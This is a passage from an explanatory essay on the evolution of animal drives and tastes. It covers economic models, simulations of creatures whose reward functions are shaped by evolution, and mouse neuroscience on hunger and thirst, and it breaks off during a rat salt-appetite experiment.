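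Something has to be added to this animal's utility to move its choice from t/2 to (s + t)/3. At its chosen *x*, a small change must make no difference to the utility it expects. The fitness part of its utility changes at the rate t/2 − x, so the added part must change at the opposite rate, x − t/2. When *x* is the best action, *t* equals 3x − s. Substituting this gives a rate of s/2 − x/2, and the term that changes at this rate is

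sx/2 − x²/4

To check this, let *s* be 3 and *t* be 0, so that the ancestral record strongly favours the food and local signs are neutral. The best action is 1. An animal that wants only offspring chooses 0, because it sees no reason to eat more than usual. With the added term, the animal's expected utility is 1.5x − 0.75x², which is highest when *x* is 1. Its expected fitness, conditional on both *s* and *t*, is then 0.5 instead of 0.

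The added term contains *s* but not *t*, so it can be set before the animal is born and still work whatever value of *t* the animal finds. If *t* is 3 instead of 0, the same taste leads the animal to choose 2, which is again the best action. Rayo and Robson prove that a similar term exists in a much wider range of cases, as long as conditions that make the action more worthwhile also tend to raise both *s* and *t*.

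The taste should be stronger the more reliable the ancestral information is compared with the local information. In one of Rayo and Robson's examples, the animal loses utility for departing from the action that ancestral experience favours. This loss is multiplied by 1 if the two kinds of information are equally reliable, and by 9 if the ancestral information deserves 90 percent of the weight. They illustrate this with hikers on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers. The rivers are the greater danger overall, because hikers meet so many of them. But hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a large carnivore and often have one to cross a river, so an inborn fear makes more sense for bears. This is an anecdote, and the model would need measurements of fear and danger to support it.

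Rayo and Robson acknowledge that other arrangements would produce the same behaviour. An animal born knowing *s* could value offspring alone, and an animal with the right response already specified for every possible *t* would need no estimates. They dismiss both as unrealistic. The argument against the first is that the knowledge would be hard to build in, and the argument against the second, which Rolls made, is that there would be too many responses to specify. Rayo and Robson still allow that evolution's use of tastes may be a historical accident. Their model therefore shows that a taste for food can work perfectly, but not that it would outcompete the alternatives.

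Both models also differ from most real animals. In each model the animal values reproductive success as well as having tastes, but a rat presumably has no opinion about how a meal will affect its number of young. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, we can represent such an animal by fixing *d* at zero. It then eats whenever *y*, its taste for food, is positive, and if eating is beneficial on average, the size of *y* doesn't matter. But the animal can no longer refuse a meal that is too dangerous, unless it also has something like a fear of predators. So the less an animal can estimate its own prospects, the more separate tastes and aversions it needs.

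### Too few offspring to learn from

Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that an animal without such estimates could not learn by trying different ways of living and staying with whichever produced more young, because one individual has too few offspring. In a population of constant size, a sexually reproducing couple has on average two offspring that replace them.

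Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe an animal choosing between two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3, so A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3. The animal tries each option once, then commits to the one that produced more, choosing at random if they tie.

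The chance that A produces two and B only one is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The chance of a tie is also 4/9, and the animal picks A in half of those cases, so it commits to A only two thirds of the time. Trying each option twice would raise this to just 74 percent, and the animal would have to reproduce four times before deciding.

An animal with an inborn preference for A always chooses correctly. Not counting offspring from the trials, it averages about 1.67 offspring, while the animal that experiments averages about 1.56. If two lineages started at the same size, the one with the preference would be about twice as large after ten generations. No animal in that lineage has to learn that A is better, because the preference spread as many ancestors who chose A left more offspring.

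An inborn preference for one feeding place is useful only while that place remains the best. If the best place changes every season, the animal has to learn where it is, and finding food gives it much more to learn from than having offspring does. Suppose one valley supplies food on 60 percent of days and another on 40 percent. After 30 days in each, an animal that compares how often it ate will pick the better valley about 94 percent of the time. It can learn this within a season because it already wants food.

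Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, made this into a general result using a bandit problem, in which an animal chooses repeatedly between two options whose odds are unknown. Robson found that the animal can adapt quickly to any odds, without any beliefs about probabilities, if its utility reflects the rate at which it can expect to produce offspring and it follows a simple rule of thumb. The rule is to alternate between the options, keep a running total of the difference in utility, and settle on the better one when the difference is large enough.

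The value an animal places on food has to reflect how much the food contributes to reproduction, which may not be proportional to the amount. Suppose one place supplies two units every day, and another supplies five units on half of days and nothing on the rest. The second supplies more food on average, but if the rate of producing offspring is proportional to the square root of the day's food, the first leads to more offspring, with average relative rates of about 1.41 and 1.12. An animal that valued every unit equally would choose the second place. It could choose the first, without counting its young, if it valued each extra unit less as it ate more.

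Robson compares this with the chess program Deep Blue, which could search all the possible moves for only a few turns ahead. It then scored the positions it reached, based on the pieces left and where they stood. A queen is valuable because having one makes winning more likely, and a program can use that value without following a game to its end. Similarly, an animal can use the value of a meal without working out what will happen to its descendants.

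### Vromen's criticism

Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, admires the rigour of Robson's models but thinks the evolutionary story behind them is weak. He doubts that our ancestors faced anything like a bandit problem, and notes that Robson offers no evidence that they did. He also thinks the rule of thumb is less simple than it looks. Keeping a running total over many trials takes memory, and an animal that remembered only its latest result might switch back and forth forever.

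Robson cites an experiment that provides a partial answer. In 1978 John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor gave great tits a bandit problem, a choice between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some immediate reward to learn more about the options, and came within 5 percent of the highest return that theory allowed. Great tits can evidently handle such problems well, whatever rule they use. The result doesn't show that these problems shaped the birds' tastes, so Vromen is right that the historical evidence is missing.

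His more serious complaint is that Robson assumes what he set out to explain. Robson's successful animals already have a utility function and can learn and compare, while their rivals have only fixed responses, so the advantage might come from the learning. Robson and Robalino's two-option example avoids this problem because the animal with the inborn preference beats one that learns. But in that example, an inborn habit of choosing A would do just as well as a preference for it. A reward beats a fixed habit, as in Rolls's argument, only when the animal can learn new ways to get it. The models therefore support selection for rewards in animals that can already learn something. They don't explain how the first rewards arose, though Samuelson and Swinkels's model shows how selection could strengthen or weaken an existing taste by small steps.

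Robson also argues that utilities are an efficient way to encode choices. To rank 100 foods, an animal could have one value for each food, or a separate inborn choice for each of the 4,950 possible pairs. Vromen asks why an animal with inborn choices would need to store them in pairs. It could, for instance, have a fixed order of preference. But an animal that used one fixed order to choose among all its foods would already have much of what economists mean by a utility function. Vromen's objection that comparing values takes effort every time is harder to answer, because Robson's calculation counts the ability to compare only once, as a fixed amount.

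Vromen's own suggestion draws on evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and on Gerd Gigerenzer's work on simple rules for making decisions. They propose that animals have many specialised mechanisms, each responding to particular conditions. Behaviour can be flexible without any general ability to compare options, because different mechanisms switch on at different times. If this is right, an animal might have no single utility function. The fourth step would still hold, since a specialised mechanism for finding water responds to signs of water and not to numbers of offspring. The suggestion is harder to reconcile with the claim that drives form one organised system.

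Vromen also objects to inferring what goes on inside the animal from its behaviour. Robson showed that any successful rule must make the animal choose as if it had the right utility function, but an animal whose responses were entirely fixed could also choose this way. Robson and Robalino try to fill this gap with an experiment on two monkeys by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz. The experimenters used each monkey's choices between gambles and certain rewards to estimate a curve of how much it valued different amounts of juice. When they gave the monkeys juice unexpectedly, the firing rates of neurons that release dopamine followed a similar curve. This is evidence that something in a monkey's brain tracks the value of juice to it, which no model of fitness could establish by itself.

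### Relatives and gene copies

The economists' models count an individual's own offspring. In their technical report *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) object that this measure can't explain altruism or cooperation. They prefer the biologist William Hamilton's measure, inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related.

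Counting relatives' offspring as well as an animal's own can reverse a result. An offspring carries half of a parent's genes, and a full sibling's offspring carries a quarter of them on average. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its full sibling can raise three more loses a half and gains three quarters, but a model that counts only its own offspring shows a loss. A worker honeybee that never lays an egg is a more extreme case. She has no offspring however well she forages, so in such a model no taste for nectar could be better than any other.

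The models can accommodate this if "success" means gene copies passed on through any relative. Samuelson and Swinkels's condition for the best taste keeps the same form, with *D* as the true difference in gene copies. Korb and Brumley accept that biologists can translate inclusive fitness into the language of individual fitness, though they think the translation is cumbersome and explains little. The two measures will often give the same result for thirst, since drinking mainly benefits the animal that drinks. The wider measure also makes fitness harder to pursue directly, because the animal would have to know who its relatives were, how closely they were related to it and how its actions affected their young.

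Korb and Brumley accept Samuelson and Swinkels's general idea that tastes make up for errors in prediction, but read them as claiming that the strength of a taste is unrelated to how much the action contributes to fitness. If that were true, it would be a problem for the fourth step, which needs proxies that correlate with fitness. But Samuelson and Swinkels say that a choice with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility. They deny only that the utility equals the average value.

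Korb and Brumley suggest that animals might underestimate both the benefits of good actions and the harm of bad ones, so selection would add a liking for good actions and a dislike of bad ones. This doesn't follow from Samuelson and Swinkels's model. An animal that halved every gain and loss would still know which actions were beneficial, so it wouldn't need the added likes and dislikes.

Their historical argument is better. They think feelings that push an animal towards some actions and away from others are simpler than predictions and so probably evolved first. An animal that can't predict the results of its actions has only these feelings to guide it. If they favoured harmful actions, its lineage would tend to die out, so the earliest feelings must on the whole have favoured beneficial ones.

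## Simulations in which drives evolve

The economists' models show which tastes would be best for an animal that makes one decision at a time. In a simulation, an artificial creature can make thousands of decisions and learn from them, and researchers can compare creatures that find different things rewarding. Several of these simulations use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a creature learns by trial and error to get more reward. The reward is a number that the creature generates internally at each step, such as 1 if it has just eaten and 0 if it hasn't. The rule that assigns these numbers, called the reward function, is inborn and stays the same for life, while the creature's behaviour changes as it learns.

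### A creature that gets hungry and thirsty

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated what a creature finds rewarding from what counts towards its fitness. Their creature lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is always in one corner and water always in another. These corners differ between creatures' worlds, so no inborn route would work in all of them.

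At each step the creature can move one square, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step. After it drinks, its thirst has a one in ten chance of returning at each later step. If it tries to eat while thirsty, nothing happens. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry in a life of 75,000 steps, so drinking doesn't directly add to fitness.

The creature learns by a standard method called Q-learning. For each action in each situation, it keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward will eventually follow. After every action it updates the estimate:

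new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + 0.99 × best Q in the next situation)

Here *α* sets how fast the creature learns, and the 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. A situation consists of where the creature is and whether it is hungry or thirsty. The creature usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally a random one.

Singh and his co-authors did not simulate natural selection. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst, and measured the average fitness of creatures that had them. These were the values in the best one:

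| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The best reward function therefore penalises thirst, although fitness does not count it. The creature is hungry nearly all the time, and while it is hungry, its reward at each step is 0.04 lower if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone had a penalty of this kind. Fitness peaked when the penalty was about 0.04. When the penalty was too large, creatures drank plenty but ate too little. The bottom row seems to favour being thirsty, but Singh and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because creatures are so rarely free of hunger.

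A creature rewarded only for eating could also learn to drink, since Q-learning would find the best behaviour given unlimited time. But when the creature first eats, only its estimate for eating in that spot goes up. On later visits, credit can spread back towards the water roughly one step at a time. The credit is also unreliable, because thirst may return on the way. If the walk takes five steps, the creature arrives still able to eat about 59 percent of the time, and if it takes ten, about 35 percent. A penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile immediately, though the creature still has to learn where the water is.

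### Rewards that make up for a creature's limits

In a second experiment, Singh and his co-authors replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the creature ate it on the step after opening the box, while the box was half open. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry creature slightly more reward when a box was half open. Creatures with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when food appeared they ate at nearly their full rate straight away. Creatures rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

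In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues then tested a creature that hunts worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The creature can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and it can't remember which corridors it has just found empty. It builds a model of the world from experience and uses it to plan its moves.

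In 10,000 steps, creatures rewarded only for eating caught about one worm on average. Creatures that moved at random caught about 61. The first kind did so badly because their model led them to expect worms wherever they had found one before, and they got stuck. Creatures with the best reward function caught about 409. They also got a reward for variety, which was

1 − 1/c

where *c* is the number of steps since the creature last took the same action on the same square. This is zero for repeating an action immediately and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago. The best reward function multiplied this by 0.989 and gave only 0.147 for eating, so an action the creature hadn't taken for ten steps was worth about six times as much to it as a worm. The creatures that caught the most worms were therefore not the ones that valued worms most.

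Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, found that the benefit of such a reward depends on how well the creature can plan. They used the same corridors but let the creature see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could look. Reaching a worm could require looking eight steps ahead. A creature that couldn't look ahead at all moved at random whatever its rewards were. One that could look eight or more steps ahead did as well as possible with only a reward for eating. For creatures between these extremes, the reward for variety helped a great deal, in some cases as much as looking two steps further ahead. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's conclusion that an animal with perfect understanding would need to value only descendants. It also means that the best drives for an animal depend on its abilities as well as its surroundings.

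A reward function might do well only in the world researchers chose it for. To check this, Sorg and colleagues first built a world with a dark room, where the creature couldn't tell two squares apart and so made bad predictions. The best reward function made it dislike places where its predictions failed, and it learned to walk around the room. It caught about 895 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with 138 for a creature rewarded only for eating. They then used the same reward function in a world where a large fan blew the creature off course. There it caught about 782, compared with 335 for a creature rewarded only for eating and 806 for one with the best reward function they found for that world. An inborn preference can evidently be useful in more than one environment if it makes up for a weakness the creature takes with it. But the researchers had designed both worlds to expose this weakness,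 so the test was fairly easy.

### What a search leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what a creature could find rewarding. Only hunger and thirst could affect the rewards in the first world, so the search could not have produced a useless liking for the north-east corner, for example. The researchers included the reward for variety because they expected it to help, and they also supplied the learning method. Since the candidates always included a reward function based only on eating, the best one could not have done worse than that. The informative results are that it did much better, and that the search produced a penalty for thirst when it could have produced a bonus or neither.

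This is good evidence for the fourth step of the argument, because a creature that valued a proxy had higher fitness than one that valued only what counted toward fitness. It is weaker evidence that selection would produce such a creature, because an exhaustive search tries every candidate, while selection acts only on variants that mutation has produced. Only a narrow range of penalties for thirst was beneficial, so a single mutation that made thirst very unpleasant would have been harmful.

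In theories of reward based on homeostasis, an animal finds it rewarding when its body returns to a set level of water or energy. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that these theories rely on evolution to account for the set levels, and concludes that a formal account of goals also needs a formal account of the evolutionary process. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes it as given that evolution must have produced some inborn preferences, since nature doesn't supply organisms with a reward function. Neither argument shows that selection can produce these set levels or preferences. Showing that takes a simulation with births, deaths and inheritance.

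### Evolving the influence of hunger and mating

In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev simulated a population of creatures on a line of 900 cells where patches of grass appear at random. A creature sees only its own cell and the two beside it. It can rest, move, jump, eat or mate, and it dies when its energy runs out. If two neighbours try to mate with each other, they have a child and give it some of their energy. The creatures don't learn. Each has 63 connection strengths that determine how it responds to what it senses, and a child inherits a mixture of its parents' strengths with small mutations.

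Each creature has two internal signals, one for hunger and one for mating:

hunger = max((R₀ − R)/R₀, 0)

mating = min(R/R₁, 1)

*R* is the creature's energy and *R₀* is the ideal level. *R₁* is the level best suited to reproduction, which is half of *R₀*. A creature with a quarter of its ideal energy has a hunger signal of 0.75 and a mating signal of 0.5. In the first generation these signals had no effect on behaviour, so any later effect had to evolve.

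The researchers compared this population with one whose signals they had switched off. When grass was very scarce, both died out. With ten times as much grass, only the population with the signals survived. With another tenfold increase, both survived, but the one with the signals grew larger. Creatures without the signals evolved to eat when they saw grass, mate when they saw a neighbour and otherwise rest. Creatures with the signals evolved to stop mating when their energy was low and to concentrate on mating when it was high.

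In this simulation, selection did give a drive its influence over behaviour. But Burtsev and colleagues wrote the formulas for the signals and gave the first generation instincts to eat and mate. Switching off the signals also left a creature unable to sense its own energy. The comparison therefore shows that a signal of low energy is useful, and that selection can connect that signal to behaviour once a creature has it.

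Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, found that creatures that learn also need a reward for mating. They put 500 creatures in a simulated world with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. The creatures inherited decision rules and could adjust their preferences by learning, but did not pass on what they had learned. When energy was the only reward, they learned not to mate, because each parent gives a third of its energy to its child. The population had almost died out after 15,000 steps. When the researchers added a fixed reward for mating, the population survived.

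Without learning, the population lasted only about 1,000 steps. This is weak evidence about evolution, because creatures couldn't mate until they were 1,000 steps old, so evolution had almost no time to work. The result for mating is more useful. A fixed tendency to mate can be enough for an animal that doesn't learn, but an animal that learns from its rewards can unlearn the tendency if it is rewarded only for energy. The researchers added the reward for mating by hand, so the experiment shows why selection would favour such a reward but not how it would evolve.

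### Evolving the evaluation itself

Ackley and Littman (1991) let selection shape the evaluation as well. Their creatures live among plants, carnivores, walls and trees that provide shelter, and each has two small neural networks. The evaluation network rates how good the creature's situation is. It is inherited and stays fixed for life. The action network chooses moves, and learning adjusts its inherited settings. A creature becomes more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the rating rises afterward, and less likely if it falls. If the evaluation network gives dangerous situations high ratings, the creature will learn behavior that leads to its death.

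Ackley and Littman found that populations with both evolution and learning far outlasted the others, but they gave no statistical tests and few of the settings needed to repeat the experiment. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of creature. They also tried creatures that used short lists of adjustable rules in place of neural networks. This table gives the average number of steps before a population died out, with each trial stopping at 2,000:

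| | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Inheritance only | 837 | 1,013 |

Creatures that combined learning with inheritance did best, as in the original. But creatures that learned without inheriting anything did nearly as well, even though selection could not have improved their evaluations. Inheritance added about 60 steps for the neural networks and 130 for the lists of rules. Some of that gain may have come from better starting behaviour, which creatures inherited along with their evaluations. Creatures with neural networks that inherited but did not learn did worse than creatures that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. The new figures support Ackley and Littman's ranking, but evolved evaluations seem to have helped only modestly, at least over such short runs.

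In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) objected on different grounds that Ackley and Littman's evaluation network received the creature's health and energy as inputs. These two quantities determined which creatures died and which reproduced, so the network only had to give higher ratings when health and energy were high to be useful. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo supplied the same two inputs.

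In Batali and Grundy's simulations, each world has 16 situations and four possible actions. A creature senses each situation as a four-digit string of ones and zeros. Every situation adds −1, 0 or 1 to the creature's fitness, but the creature never receives this number. It inherits an evaluation network and an action network, which learns from the evaluation network. The evaluation network's settings are random in the first generation and stay fixed during each creature's life. The 60 creatures in each generation reproduce roughly in proportion to their average fitness.

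In one of the three worlds, selection produced evaluations that were good enough to learn from. After 200 generations, the correlation between a creature's ratings and the true fitness values was just over 0.7. Average fitness was 0.44 for creatures whose behaviour was entirely inborn, 0.58 for those that went through the situations 100 times, and 0.63 for those that went through them 500 times. In the other two worlds, the correlations were lower and learning did not reliably help. Batali and Grundy attribute the difference to which tasks were hard in each world. In the successful world, it was fairly easy to tell good situations from bad and to predict where an action would lead, but harder to know the right action in each situation. Evolution could work on the first task and learning on the rest. An evaluation network is less useful if evaluating situations is as hard as knowing what to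 do in them.

The evolved ratings were never perfectly accurate, and some inaccuracies helped the creatures learn or choose well. Inborn behaviour also kept improving. With one design, untrained creatures from generation 400 did better than generation 20 did after all its training. Once creatures could learn the right behaviour, those born closest to it spent less time learning, so selection gradually made it inborn. Drives and fixed responses can thus evolve together, and a good drive may eventually become less necessary.

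These experiments are the most direct evidence that selection can turn a random evaluation into a useful one without any hint about what fitness depends on. But the simulated worlds are tiny, and the creatures started with a separate evaluation network and a way to learn from it. Vromen's complaint that models of this kind assume the ability to learn and compare therefore still applies.

### Perfect behaviour without a drive

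Selection can also produce excellent behaviour in creatures that have no separate evaluation. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes artificial animals, or "animats", that move left and right beneath falling blocks. They have to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide, and their fitness is the number they get right. An animat's brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off. The elements start with no connections, and the animats don't learn. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced animats that never made a mistake, some with only two hidden elements.

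Albantakis accepts that "it is trying to catch the small blocks" describes such an animat's behaviour perfectly, but points out that this is also the rule the experimenter used for selection. We may learn nothing from it about the animat itself. In a similar task, even animats with ten hidden elements stored only about 0.6 bits of information about their surroundings beyond what their sensors were detecting, which is less than the answer to one yes-or-no question. Finding information in a brain also doesn't show that the brain uses it.

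Albantakis thinks that for a goal to belong to the animat, the parts of its brain must at least affect one another in loops, a condition from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Six of the 13 perfect populations had brains with loops. In the others, signals passed only one way, from sensors to motors, and these animats were just as fit. A harder task that required more memory led to more loops, but Albantakis doesn't think even these animats had goals of their own.

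Even without that theory, the animats support Vromen's objection to inferring an animal's internal workings from its behaviour. The result also fits the earlier point that a fixed response can be enough where little changes. An animat has no bodily needs, and each small block is worth the same however many it has caught, so a drive that rose and fell like hunger would not have made it fitter.

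## How hunger and thirst steer behaviour

The simulated creatures got their hunger and thirst signals from formulas the researchers wrote. In a living animal, these signals come from the body, and neuroscientists can now follow them in mice. Researchers can make chosen neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when the neurons are active, then record the glow through an optical fibre or a tiny microscope. They can also use light or a drug to switch the neurons on or off and see how the mouse behaves.

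### From dehydration to drinking

Dehydration makes a mouse's blood more concentrated and reduces its volume. The subfornical organ, a small structure deep in the brain, can detect both changes because the blood–brain barrier doesn't seal it off. In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) recorded the activity of neurons there that make a mouse drink. Injections of concentrated salt quickly activated these neurons. Mannitol, a sugar alcohol, had a similar effect at the same strength, so the neurons respond to the overall concentration of the blood rather than to salt in particular. Substances that lowered the volume or pressure of the blood activated them more slowly. These slower responses depended on the hormone angiotensin and disappeared when the researchers blocked it.

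A night without water also activated the neurons. When the mice could drink again, the activity began to fall at the first lick and was much lower within a minute. The mice kept drinking until the activity was back to normal. The state of the blood can start thirst, but the mice stopped drinking long before their blood had recovered. Five minutes after they started, it was still as concentrated as before.

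The researchers then switched the neurons off, which stopped dehydrated mice from drinking but didn't stop hungry mice from eating. The dehydrated mice started drinking about two minutes after the silencing ended. Switching the neurons on makes mice that need no water drink eagerly. A mouse's drinking therefore follows the activity of these neurons, even when the state of its blood would normally lead it to do the opposite.

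Zimmerman and colleagues also looked for what quiets the neurons. The sight of water had no effect, and neither did several hundred licks at an empty bottle. Very salty water quieted the neurons as quickly as fresh water did, but their activity rose again after about a minute. Cold water reduced the activity more per lick than warm water did. Cold, dry metal in the mouth also quieted the neurons, which may be why thirsty rodents lick cold metal and people find ice chips refreshing.

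The first signal therefore comes from sensations in the mouth and throat, and a slower one corrects it if the liquid is too salty. Zimmerman and colleagues suspected a sensor in the gullet or stomach. Later work from the same laboratory, led by Zachary Knight, found a signal from the gut, according to NYSCF's *A Gut Feeling*. The neurons combine this signal with others from the blood, mouth and throat, as Zimmerman explains in Inverse's *Scientists discover the origin of thirst in the brain*.

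Thirst can also start before the body is short of water. When hungry mice ate without access to water, the activity of their thirst neurons rose as soon as the meal began and levelled off within 15 minutes, before the food had made their blood more concentrated. Silencing these neurons during meals greatly reduced how much the mice drank but not how much they ate. Drinking with food therefore prevents a water shortage that digestion would otherwise cause.

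The system that saves water also acts early. Some neurons release vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to water. Neuroscience News' *Neurons Anticipate Body’s Response to Food and Water* (2016) describes recordings in which these neurons became more active within seconds of a mouse starting to eat and less active within seconds of it starting to drink. They also became less active when a cue predicted water. The thirst neurons in the subfornical organ did not respond to such cues, so when a mouse expects water, its kidneys can start to save less water while the mouse is still thirsty enough to drink.

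### Hunger and the sight of food

Hunger depends heavily on AgRP neurons, named after the agouti-related protein they make. They are in the hypothalamus, near the base of the brain, and become more active when an animal is short of energy. Ghrelin, a hormone whose level rises with hunger, excites them. Leptin, whose level reflects the body's fat stores, inhibits them over hours. Activating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. However, *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (2025) notes that destroying them in adult mice has reduced eating in some experiments but not in others. They may therefore not be the only source of hunger.

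In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) gave a food pellet to ten mice that had gone without food overnight. The signal from the mice's AgRP neurons fell by 37 percent within five minutes, and about 96 percent of the fall happened before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Researchers had expected these neurons to quiet down gradually as a meal replenished the body.

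How far the signal fell depended on the food and on the mouse's chances of eating it. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54 percent in hungry mice and by 24 percent in well-fed mice, which hardly responded to ordinary pellets. When hungry mice could see and smell peanut butter but not reach it, the signal fell by 39 percent within two minutes. When they could only smell it, the signal fell by 12 percent and returned to its starting level within eight minutes. If the researchers took a pellet away after two minutes, the signal rose again, but much more slowly than it had fallen.

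These recordings combined the light from many neurons, so a few neurons could have been doing the opposite of the rest. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley, Xu and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings of individual AgRP neurons in four hungry mice. When the mice got food, activity fell in 106 of 110 neurons and rose in only one. A false pellet, such as a block of wood, reduced activity only until the mouse touched it. Part of the response was learned. A brief light and sound reduced activity only after the researchers had repeatedly followed them with food.

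If the mouse eats, food in its gut keeps the neurons' activity low. Nutrients put directly into the stomach do the same, in proportion to their calories. Drugs that imitate incretins, hormones the gut releases after a meal, also reduce AgRP neurons' activity. In *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* (2025), such drugs made mice eat less, and switching the neurons back on partly restored their eating. This fits the idea that gut hormones reduce hunger partly through AgRP neurons, although switching the neurons on could also have increased eating by a separate route.

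Chen and colleagues proposed that the early fall in activity stops an animal from searching for food once it has found some. Knight, who led that study too, told UCSF (2015) that the neurons might control the decision to go to the grocery store rather than to take the next bite. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (2025) adds some support, since turning AgRP activity up or down changed how mice explored unfamiliar objects. On this view, AgRP activity drives the search until food is within reach. That doesn't explain why the mouse then eats, since the neurons that make it hungry are almost quiet by the first bite.

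### Whether hunger is unpleasant

Perhaps AgRP activity is unpleasant and an animal learns how to get rid of it. Finding food would bring some relief, but the unpleasantness would return if the animal didn't eat. Betley and colleagues tested whether mice try to avoid this activity.

Researchers gave well-fed mice two flavoured gels without any calories. The mice ate one flavour under light meant to activate their AgRP neurons and the other with the light off. Afterwards, the eight mice with light-sensitive neurons liked the flavour paired with light less than they had before, unlike six control mice. In hungry mice, the researchers instead silenced the neurons while the mice ate one flavour. These mice came to prefer that flavour, even though it had not given them any energy.

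Mice showed similar preferences for places when no food was present. Hungry mice spent more time in the part of a box where the researchers had silenced their AgRP neurons. Well-fed mice did not, presumably because they had little hunger to relieve. In another test, light activated the AgRP neurons of 12 well-fed mice whenever they entered one side of the box, and over seven sessions they learned to avoid that side. Twelve other mice also learned to avoid the side where light activated their thirst neurons.

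The unpleasantness seems to be mild. Mice did not learn to dislike a new taste when AgRP stimulation followed it, as they would if it had made them sick. The researchers also tried and failed to teach mice to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to switch the neurons off. Since the mice did not learn to work for it, quieting these neurons was not by itself a reward in Rolls's sense. The task may have been too hard because AgRP stimulation takes minutes to affect eating, and a mouse might not connect a delayed effect with an earlier lever press.

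Relief did matter when the mice had to work for food. Betley and colleagues taught 22 mice to press a lever for pellets that required more and more presses. Half then stayed hungry, while the other half had plenty to eat but had their AgRP neurons stimulated throughout each session. In the first session, both groups pressed about equally often. The hungry mice kept this up for 15 sessions, but the stimulated mice gradually slowed until they pressed almost as little as mice without stimulation. They still ate as much as before when food was freely available, so they had not come to dislike it. They seem to have learned that food was not worth so much work when eating it did not quiet the neurons.

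There is similar evidence for thirst. A Stanford team found that certain neurons make dehydration unpleasant, according to Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst*. People also describe hunger and thirst as unpleasant, but the mouse experiments measure only what the animals avoid and prefer, not how they feel.

Relief is probably only part of why a hungry animal eats. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes experiments in which researchers stimulated AgRP neurons before food was available and then stopped. Mice came to prefer the food they ate afterwards, and a single trial could make them overeat it later. This is compatible with the earlier result because the two experiments tested different moments. A mouse may dislike the neurons' activity while it lasts and still find food more rewarding for some time afterwards.

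More recent experiments have connected AgRP neurons to dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), five well-fed mice did a task with separate cues for food and water. Activating their AgRP neurons raised their performance on the food trials from about 22 to 65 percent. It also made dopamine neurons respond more strongly to food cues in particular.

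In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (2026), activating AgRP neurons increased dopamine release when mice received food, but not when they received a plastic tube. Chocolate-flavoured pellets had a modest effect the first time and a much larger one after the mice had tried them. Hunger therefore raises the value of things the animal already knows to be food, rather than making everything more attractive.

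### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

A hungry animal might learn what to want by eating and finding that it feels better. To test whether a drive can give something value without such learning, experimenters need an animal that has never experienced the state that triggers the drive. They can use salt deficiency, because laboratory rats normally get plenty of salt.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube squirted salt water, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall came with sugar water, and a third came with nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

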